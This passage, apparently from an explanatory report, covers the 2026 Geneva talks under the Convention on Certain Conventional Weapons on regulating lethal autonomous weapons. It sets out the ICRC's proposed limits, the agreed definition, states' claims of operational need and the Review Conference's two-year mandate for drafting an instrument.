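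At the Geneva talks, the ICRC explained that people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them, which does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Its proposed limits set no fixed numbers for the size of the area a weapon may operate in or how long it may operate there.

The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location or how an army uses them or intends to use them. A bridge or a civilian truck can stop being a lawful target within hours, and a weapon trained only on its appearance could not detect the change. This limit would rule out a drone that searches for propane tanks at a gas station, as Ukrainian investigators believe the one in Zaporizhzhia did.

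The ship could probably still use its automatic mode under these rules. Attack drones are military by nature, and the mode covers a small area for a short time. The crew would have to be able to switch it off, but having that ability doesn't reduce the number of shots the ship can fire.

The ban on targeting people would only slightly slow a gun defending a position against soldiers on foot, because an operator has time to approve each shot. It would restrict armies more where jamming has cut every link, and it would have prohibited the reported "Terminator" test near Bakhmut. The ICRC wants the ban in order to prevent such uses. An army short of soldiers might see it as giving up one of the few missions that only full autonomy can perform.

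### Claims of operational need in the experts' text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its group of governmental experts adopted "a set of elements of an instrument", which lists possible rules but leaves open whether they would be binding.

The agreed definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by its operator. In a working paper before the session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to narrow the draft definition, because all the other rules depend on it.

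According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore probably meet the definition even while the crew has it set to wait for approval. The chair also made nearly the same distinction as the American directive between a particular formation that people have picked out and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Under that distinction, a weapon that people approve for an area and a period counts as autonomous.

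The legal scholar Aurel Sari warns in the EJIL: Talk! article that the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be functionally integrated, but the final text requires only that they operate together. A distant radar that happens to pass data to the ship might then count as part of an autonomous weapon.

Some of the proposed rules, such as the ban on making civilians the object of attack, leave no room for military necessity. Others depended on claims about what armed forces can or must do:

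| Provision in a draft | Claim of operational need |
|---|---|
| People must keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation | Singapore: in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully |
| Users limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack | Israel: these are practical tools for some circumstances, not requirements for every attack |
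| A person must make or authorise certain changes to the system | Israel: a system may lawfully update itself within preset limits, with no person involved at that moment |
| States may not keep autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States need a few for training and for developing countermeasures |

The exception in the last row comes from an earlier draft by the same group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which would have allowed only "the minimum quantity necessary". The other claims come from the debate in the group's final session.

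Singapore's objection is the speed argument, and Norway answered it well. Norway said the provision would require only that, if the law calls for a fresh judgment, someone can apply the result to the weapon. It would not require constant control. The crew facing 30 fast drones could not reassess each target, but it could switch off the automatic mode after seeing the weapon fire at a helicopter, which would probably satisfy Norway's reading.

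Israel wanted the limits to be optional. The ICRC opposed this, arguing that they were already a minimum and reflected how armed forces use existing weapons. Canada rejected the idea that the limits were cumulative obligations, while Pakistan did not want states to pick and choose among them.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also asked the group to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone has to authorise more. Such a limit would slow the weapon only slightly. If the ship had to stop after 15 shots for a 5-second renewal, it would shoot down 27 of the fast drones instead of 30, and it would still shoot down 30 if an officer renewed the authorisation early. The limit could also prevent much of the harm when something goes wrong. With a limit of 4, the faulty air-defence battery described earlier would fire 4 missiles at friendly aircraft instead of 16.

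According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted text requires control and human judgment. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Before the group adopted the text, Turkey stated for the record that it read one of the control provisions as allowing autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection". If other governments read it the same way, the text will do little to restrict automatic ship defence.

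### Geneva, November 2026

The experts' report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

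JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, instead of agreeing on a treaty mandate, governments gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The group must work by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block the result.

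The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, while JURIST names both Russia and the United States. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In September, Russia had accepted that human control was important but said each state should decide what form it takes.

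Neither government is reported to have opposed a treaty on the ground that humans are too slow. Russia came closest when it cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The speed argument came up mainly in the experts' debate over particular provisions, where delegates could answer it by narrowing the wording.
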